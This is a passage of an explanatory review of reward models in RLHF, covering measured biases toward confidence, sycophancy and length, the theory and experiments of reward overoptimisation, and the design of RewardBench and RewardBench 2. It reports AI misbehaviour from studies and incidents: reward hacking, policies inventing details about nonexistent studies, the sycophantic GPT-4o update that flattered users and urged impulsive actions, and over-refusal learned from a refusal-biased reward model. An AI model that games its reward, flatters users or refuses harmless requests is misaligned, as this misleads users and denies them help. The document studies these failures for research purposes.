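Pairwise accuracy cannot show which qualities a reward model has detected, so Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internal representations in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They froze each reward model, took the internal vector from which it computes its score, and trained a small classifier on that vector to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels for each quality, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds a middle label, such as partially correct.

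GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Some of that drop is expected, because a random guess is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. But the drop was very uneven, with harmlessness falling from 90.9% to 87.3% and correctness from 72.6% to 51.5%. Similarly, the top model on RM-Bench averaged 95.7% on safety and 54.5% on code. Both benchmarks suggest that reward models detect danger much better than they detect partial error.

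MRMBench's averages need careful interpretation. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, as would happen if the classifier gave nearly every answer the more common label. The method measures what information the vector contains, but the final score may depend little on that information.

### Confidence and agreement

Reward models tend to penalise qualifications, which can be the most important part of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them near the top of current rankings. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers without changing the content. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models usually scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one would do a reader less harm.

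Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A reward model can learn it in the same way that it learns to favour longer answers. If labellers sometimes pick the answer that endorses the user's view, agreement helps to predict the label. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2024) provided the original evidence. According to Fein and colleagues' summary, it found that preference models often scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

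Fein and colleagues ran a stricter version in 2026. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. A model unaffected by the suggestion would favour a wrong one 0% of the time and a right one 100% of the time.

| Reward model | Backed a wrong suggestion | Backed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
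| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

These models had the right answer available but switched away from it in a quarter to nearly two-thirds of cases, so lack of knowledge does not explain the errors. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the cue by finding the direction that corresponds to it, a unit vector p, and subtracting that component from the model's internal vector h to get h − (p·h)p. This reduced the penalty for hedging. For sycophancy, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones, because users are often correct and so agreement and correctness overlap in the data and in the model.

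*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested the same cue with full answers. For each prompt containing a misconception, it sampled 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it, then compared their average scores. The answers that agreed scored higher on a significant share of prompts, and this share was similar across benchmarks and types of reward model. Sycophancy may also be linked to length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that a detector trained to spot answers exploiting one of these biases can also spot answers exploiting the other.

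### Judgements with no checkable answer

In creative writing, one of two error-free answers can still be much better than the other. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench in *Beyond Correctness* to test whether reward models notice such differences. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs across eight genres, including poetry, fiction and advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts. A filter removed those with serious grammatical or factual faults, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths did not differ too much.

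Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above chance. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and reasoning before the verdict gave them no consistent advantage. One generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract presents 81.8% as the result for generative reward models in general, but the three tested averaged about 65% across both languages. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's result still shows that a model can learn these preferences to a useful degree.

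The gaps between languages followed no clear pattern, with one scalar model doing better in Chinese and another in English. Ying and colleagues also stress how much scores vary by genre. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on role-playing. But nearly every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests a sample of about eleven pairs, so differences that large may be mostly chance. Two scalar models also have identical English scores in every genre, probably because of a copying error. The overall finding is more reliable because it rests on 1,800 pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since reused 263 of them to test judges of long texts.

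Leading models can also struggle to tell whether a reply sounds human. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, wanted to reward human-sounding replies from a companion chatbot. They asked leading models of 2025 whether a person or a machine had written a given reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42.1% of the time, GPT-5 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50.7%, while guessing would get about 50%. A judge trained for the task scored 90.8%, and a version that also read the preceding conversation scored 89.5%. Both had an advantage because their training data came from the same kinds of writers as the test. On a set of odd replies that had fooled an earlier judge, the version that read the conversation scored only 31.3%.

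The *Echo-N1* results for empathy were less one-sided. A generative judge had to pick the more empathetic of two replies in both presentation orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The team's 32-billion-parameter judge scored 93.3% on familiar data, ahead of Gemini's 88.8%. On replies from Kimi-K2, a model outside the training data, the team's judge fell to 69.0% and Gemini rose to 92.0%. Gemini needed a very long prompt, written with psychologists, and its accuracy collapsed when the team shortened the prompt. Gemini had also written and graded the candidate replies used to build the training data, which may have raised its score on the familiar set. Dedicated training evidently helps, but a test on familiar data can greatly overstate how well the judge will handle replies from a new source.

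### When length and structure are useful

A reward model can be right to score longer answers higher, since they may include a step or a warning that shorter ones omit. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that scores rise with length when the added text carries information, and that the relationship flattens after roughly 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues checked their empathy data by hand and found that the longer replies were often better, although a scalar model trained on that data relied too heavily on length. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models explicit measurements of length, refusal, toxicity and relevance alongside the text. The models' accuracy at separating chosen from rejected answers rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

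Ordinary data cannot separate useful length from padding because the two occur together, but controlled pairs that differ in only one property can. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model stretch them to 477 words without changing the answer. They compared both versions with an incorrect solution of about 184 words. A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct solution equally often whether it was short or long. The older DeBERTa model picked it more often when it was long, while several newer models picked it less often. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and these models now scored long answers lower, sometimes low enough to rank a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

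That test compares reward models' choices with the correct answer. When a question has no correct answer, their choices can be compared with people's on the same controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models went against the majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they went against the majority in more than half. Language models acting as judges picked the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

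Corrections that ignore this distinction can do harm. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the models had learned to penalise formatting that readers wanted. The result also depends on who judges the pairs. Crowdworkers judged the jargon pairs, and their dislike of a phrase like "adipocyte lipolysis" in an answer about exercise is good evidence of what a general reader wants, but poor evidence of what a physician needs when the technical term is the precise one.

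## What happens when a language model is optimised against the score?

A bias towards lists or flattery may lower a reward model's accuracy by only a few points on a fixed set of answers. It does more damage in training, because the language model keeps producing new answers and shifts towards whatever scores well. Some answers score well because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and optimising for the score favours both. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking, and it can lead to overoptimisation.

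### Why a search for high scores finds errors

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is that quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, about what Lambert and colleagues measured for several models on older preference data. On average, the winning answer then looks like this:

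| Answers drawn (N) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The error averages zero over all answers, but the winner's error grows with N because a large positive error helps an answer to win. True quality grows too, so in this example more searching does no harm. It only delivers less than the score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule, which for averages of zero is

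expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In the experiments, quality eventually fell, so real reward models must also make errors of another kind.

Rare, large errors are enough to make true quality fall as more answers are sampled. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as an impressive but invented citation, and that these answers outscore all others although their true quality is −1. The chance of at least one appearing is 1.6% among 16 answers, 9.5% among 100 and 63% among 1,000. The average true quality of the top-scoring answer is then 1.21, 1.51 and 0.21 respectively. A benchmark of random pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, since only 0.2% of the pairs would include such an answer.

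A low average error therefore does not guarantee a good policy. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that optimisation can concentrate on answers that the reward model greatly overrates. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, the error on that answer counts 1,000 times as much towards the average. Best-of-N sampling can make an answer up to N times as likely, so an average error of 0.01 on the starting policy's answers guarantees only that the average error on best-of-1,000 winners is no more than 10. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that results depend on how accurate the reward model is among the best answers, because optimisation moves the policy towards them.

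### The founding experiment

Tracking true quality during optimisation would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

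Two curves fit the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain R is

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

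To see where a peak falls, take the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The curve is highest where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α / 2β = 2.5, so KL = 6.25 and R = α² / 4β = 1.25

A KL divergence of 6.25 corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt. Sixteen answers give a gain of 0.99, or 79% of the maximum, and 60,000 give 1.16, so most of the computation past the first few dozen answers adds little to the gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at βd, when ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at d = 4.5.

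Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model size, while β fell steadily as the size grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1 and move the peak to d = 10.3. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons improved results, but repeating the same data four times did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

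One riddle in the experiment was what is full of holes but still holds water. With N at 10, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N at 100, the top choice was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With N at 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also a reward model and has its own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, so the loss from optimising against human labels could be larger.

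### What later work confirms and revises

Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. The same pattern can occur when the reward is based on written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical prompts with rubric rewards reached its best gold score on a separate set of health questions, 31.2%, around step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. On science prompts, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

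Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot help, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3. The team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, though for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted about as well. If the gain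 were exactly proportional to that square root, the 500-fold increase in data would have raised it by 40%. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs checking in actual training.

The fall in quality may be milder under ordinary training conditions. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used one and found that the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

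unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

By the end of training, the unmatched share was 41% to 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model. In best-of-64 sampling, training the reward model on more data reduced the average unmatched share from 42% with 5,000 preference pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for larger ones.

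A flat average can hide serious changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and novels. Policies trained against a reward model built on Qwen invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against one built on Llama invented far less, but they stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% or 98% unanswered depending on the policy. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident specifics and the Llama one to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and each policy learned the behaviour its reward model scored highly.

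A common response is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, which corrects the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the gain, so going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and a simulated labeller. Overoptimisation shrank but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Keeping the preference data from every round worked much better than using only the newest.

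*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used generative reward models, or judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies for creative writing. Larger judges generally led to better writing, and judges that answered directly usually led to better writing than those that reasoned first. A judge saved partway through its own training sometimes gave better rewards than the finished one.

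A reward model can also fail by giving too weak a signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

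### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard is the penalty on KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026, although some large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it does not fix the flaws in the score.

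Early stopping means ending training before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Developers can't tell from the proxy score when quality has peaked, so to know when to stop they need an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements.

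Short trial runs can mislead too. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a reward model in controlled ways and predicted how the policy would change. For example, if answers with more headings gain more from the alteration than other answers to the same prompt, the policy should start to use more headings. Their predictions gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the forecasts agreed across starting policies. They also correctly ranked the alterations by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 steps. That ranking had reversed by step 200, although it held for three realistic upgrades to the reward model. The strength of the KL penalty did not affect the policy's initial response.

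### When a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty while being no better than the starting policy. The paper names the problem after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

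Suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, also raises its average by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. Nearly all of its answers are unchanged, so true quality hardly changes. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4.

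Real reward models may not be this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points for a KL divergence of about 13. They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Independence is doubtful in practice, because a bias towards length, for instance, makes the error depend on the answer's content. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

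*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more heavily for making rare answers common. Both policies in the example have a chi-squared divergence, a closely related measure, of about 100 from the starting policy. The paper proves that any fixed limit on Rényi divergence rules out unlimited reward, but only for tails somewhat lighter than the one in the example.

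### Ensembles and audits

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose the five models score one answer at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0, and all score another at 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2.84, because of one outlier. Its lowest score is 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 1.59, so the second answer scores higher under both cautious rules.

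With the cautious rules, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, even with 25% of the training labels flipped. Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, and this stronger penalty also limited performance. Ensembles help less when all the members share an error. Five models trained on the same data may all overrate the same invented citation, and then neither the lowest score nor the variance would reveal the error.

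Later evidence is less favourable. In the *Rent-Seeking* experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores from reward models built on different base models. Independent judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, against 66.6% with no remedy. The win rate was 60.4% with a penalty on length and 71.4% with random audits. In the audits, the team replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a fifth of the training answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. Rarer audits with larger penalties barely helped. Audits also require a scorer more reliable than the reward model, which in a specialist field may mean an expert.

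Best-of-N sampling also has cautious variants. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and offers an alternative whose performance does not decline as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that eliminates reward hacking in theory, but concedes that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

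### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released, then withdrew, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

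The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no reward curves, so the case cannot show how much each change contributed or whether quality rose before it fell.

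OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, which are close to the reward signal used to train the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no sycophancy test that might have confirmed their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the user results, and later called that decision wrong. It then added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

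## What do RewardBench and RewardBench 2 show?

The GPT-4o rollback showed why developers need an independent check on a reward model, preferably before they train a policy against it. Until 2024, developers mostly measured a reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data, where disagreement between labellers makes scores less informative. In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of answers in which one was better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Reward models soon scored close to 100%, and in June 2025 Ai2 published a harder successor, RewardBench 2.

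### How RewardBench works

The first version has 2,985 trios, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. They fall into four sections.

| Section | Trios | What usually makes the chosen answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A much stronger model wrote it |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the instruction, while the other answer misses it slightly |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds harmful |
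| Reasoning | 1,431 | Its mathematics or code is correct |

The easiest Chat trios compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, with one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to fool language models acting as judges. In many of these pairs, the rejected answer is fluent but responds to a slightly different question. In the code trios, the two answers often differ by only one or two tokens.

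The reward model scores each answer separately. It wins the trio if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by any margin, such as 1.8 to 1.7. Accuracy is the share of trios won, and guessing would win 50%.

A fifth component, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on four older preference test sets. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of the other sections because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. For Starling-RM-34B, which came first in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, the calculation is

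(96.9 + 57.2 + 88.2 + 88.5 + 0.5 × 71.4) / 4.5 = 81.4

where the figures are the scores for Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning and Prior Sets.

### An uneven profile

Starling scored almost 40 points lower on Chat Hard than on Chat, which its overall score doesn't show. Its results varied even more within Chat Hard. It chose the better answer in 91.0% of LLMBar's ordinary trios, but fell below chance on three of the four adversarial sets, scoring 47.8%, 39.1% and 31.3%. Lambert and colleagues explain that reward models struggle when two answers share a style and differ slightly in subject.

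Length probably also contributed. In those three sets the rejected answers average between 1.6 and 2.5 times the length of the chosen ones, counting the prompt. In the fourth, the lengths are about equal and Starling scored 76.6%. In the easiest Chat trios the chosen answers are longer, averaging 591 tokens against 167 for the rejected ones. A reward model that simply favoured long answers would do well on easy Chat trios and badly on much of Chat Hard.

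Other models had different weaknesses. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, tested through its implicit DPO reward, scored 57.3% on Chat and 70.2% on Chat Hard. In the Safety section, it preferred a refusal in 93.0% of trios about dangerous requests, but when a harmless prompt merely contained an alarming word, it preferred the helpful answer only 41.6% of the time. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal in only 18.0% of the dangerous trios and the helpful answer in 94.8% of the harmless ones. A policy trained against Qwen1.5-14B-Chat would tend to refuse too much, and one trained against UltraRM-13b would tend to comply too readily. The section scores are much more useful than the overall score for spotting such problems.

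### Saturation and leaked prompts

The best open model that Lambert and colleagues tested, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall. A year later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.8 for the best of its own reward models. It also compared 31 leading open models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were built directly or indirectly on the same model or had very similar training data.

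Some of the high scores were due to training data that overlapped with the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, reported this overlap for several top models in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. It came from Magpie, a method that gets a language model to invent user prompts by giving it an almost empty conversation. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Lambert thought Meta had probably trained its model on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the model then reproduced. The Skywork team, whose first preference dataset contained the overlap, removed the matching samples in a second version. The same article says that intent is hard to establish, but argues that the episode showed how developers can select public data to do well on a popular benchmark. Ai2 has since frozen the RewardBench leaderboard.

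*reWordBench* found formatting clues in the mathematics trios, and these also inflated some results. A Reasoning score of 97% is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical judgement than it appears.

### How RewardBench 2 differs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to fix several of these problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot and agreed to share, so reward models at the time could not have trained on them. The team also checked that the prompts did not overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models. Ai2 has now published the dataset, so newer reward models could have trained on it.

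For most prompts in RewardBench 2, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% in RewardBench. The table shows results for the top model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge. They come from the revised paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
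|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 79.5 |

RewardBench 2 establishes the right answer differently in each domain. For precise instructions, the team added requirements to the prompts, such as answering without the letter "u", and used a program to check which answers complied. All four answers to a prompt came from the same language model, to keep differences in general quality from interfering. For mathematics, the team took the most common result across many sampled answers as correct and then checked every example by hand. The Focus domain is closer to Chat Hard in the first RewardBench. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the answers to the altered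 prompt became the wrong answers to the original. For example, one prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected answer describes the environmental effects instead.

The Ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 4.0, green 3.0, violet 1.5 and brown 1.2. It passes the first test because brown comes last, but fails the second because red and violet are 2.5 points apart while violet and brown are only 0.3 apart. Training a policy on these scores would favour red over violet much more strongly than violet over brown, a problem that ordinary pairwise accuracy would not detect.

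Precise instruction following is the hardest domain for most models. The paper's introduction still gives scores below 40% for leading models, but several score above 50% in the revised table. The domain has only 160 prompts, so random variation alone gives the leader's 66.3% a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so each of these prompts counts three times as much as a Focus prompt.

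### Later scores

An experimental version of the leading Skywork model scored even higher, at 86.5. Liu and colleagues trained both models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. For the experimental version, they also used the pairs they had left out, swapping the chosen and rejected answers where the labels appeared to be wrong.

A generative judge has since reached almost the same score. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model follows a written procedure for judging, consults rubrics and checking tools as needed, and records its evidence for each criterion. This raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's RewardBench 2 score from 81.1 to 85.0, and to 86.0 with extra material specific to each example. The commercial judges compared, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and scored about 65. The strongest models of late 2026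 may do considerably better.

A model can rank high on RewardBench 2 and still do poorly on a closely related test. Chen and colleagues also report results for IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a judge ranks answers by their adherence to instructions. It scores judges by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the correct order. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.133, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.513, or about 76%. The Skywork model's lead on precise instructions in RewardBench 2 evidently depends on the kind of instruction and how the benchmark presents it.

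### How much of the fall comes from the format

Malik and colleagues report that leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. This does not mean that they judge the new answers 20 points less accurately, because picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If its three comparisons were independent, it would win all three with probability

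0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The score would fall from 90% to about 73% with no loss of skill.

The three comparisons are not fully independent, because they all involve the same correct answer. If the reward model scores that answer too low, it may get all three wrong. Random scoring gets 50% of pairs right, so the formula predicts 12.5% accuracy with four answers, but the actual figure is 25%. If the scores instead follow bell curves of equal width, 90% accuracy on pairs becomes about 78% with four answers, and 95% becomes about 88%.

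Real results are close to this estimate. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested several judges on both benchmarks, and also split RewardBench 2 into pairs by matching the correct answer with each wrong one.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 as pairs | RewardBench 2, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 97.6% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
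| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 75.8% | 67.5% |

The Skywork model lost 10 points between the first and last columns. The change of format accounted for 7.4 of those points, and the change of content for only 2.6. For the two Qwen judges, the change of format accounted for 70% and 81% of the drop.

These figures leave out Ties and weight every prompt equally, which makes them higher than the official scores. The official average gives the small, hard domains as much weight as the large, easy ones. For the leading Skywork model, averaging the five domains other than Ties gives 84.7%, while weighting every prompt equally would give 89.2%. Much of the apparent difficulty of RewardBench 2 therefore comes from its scoring rules. A harder format is still useful because it separates models that would otherwise all score near 100%, and it is closer to best-of-N sampling.

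### What the base model contributes

A reward model's benchmark score depends on both its preference data and the language model it started from. To separate the two effects, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models. They varied the starting model and used two preference datasets, one from Skywork and one made for Tulu 3, Ai2's family of open language models. The table shows the best reward model for some combinations.

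| Starting model | Preference data | Mathematics | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 71.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 63.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 66.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 61.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 69.9 | 81.3 |

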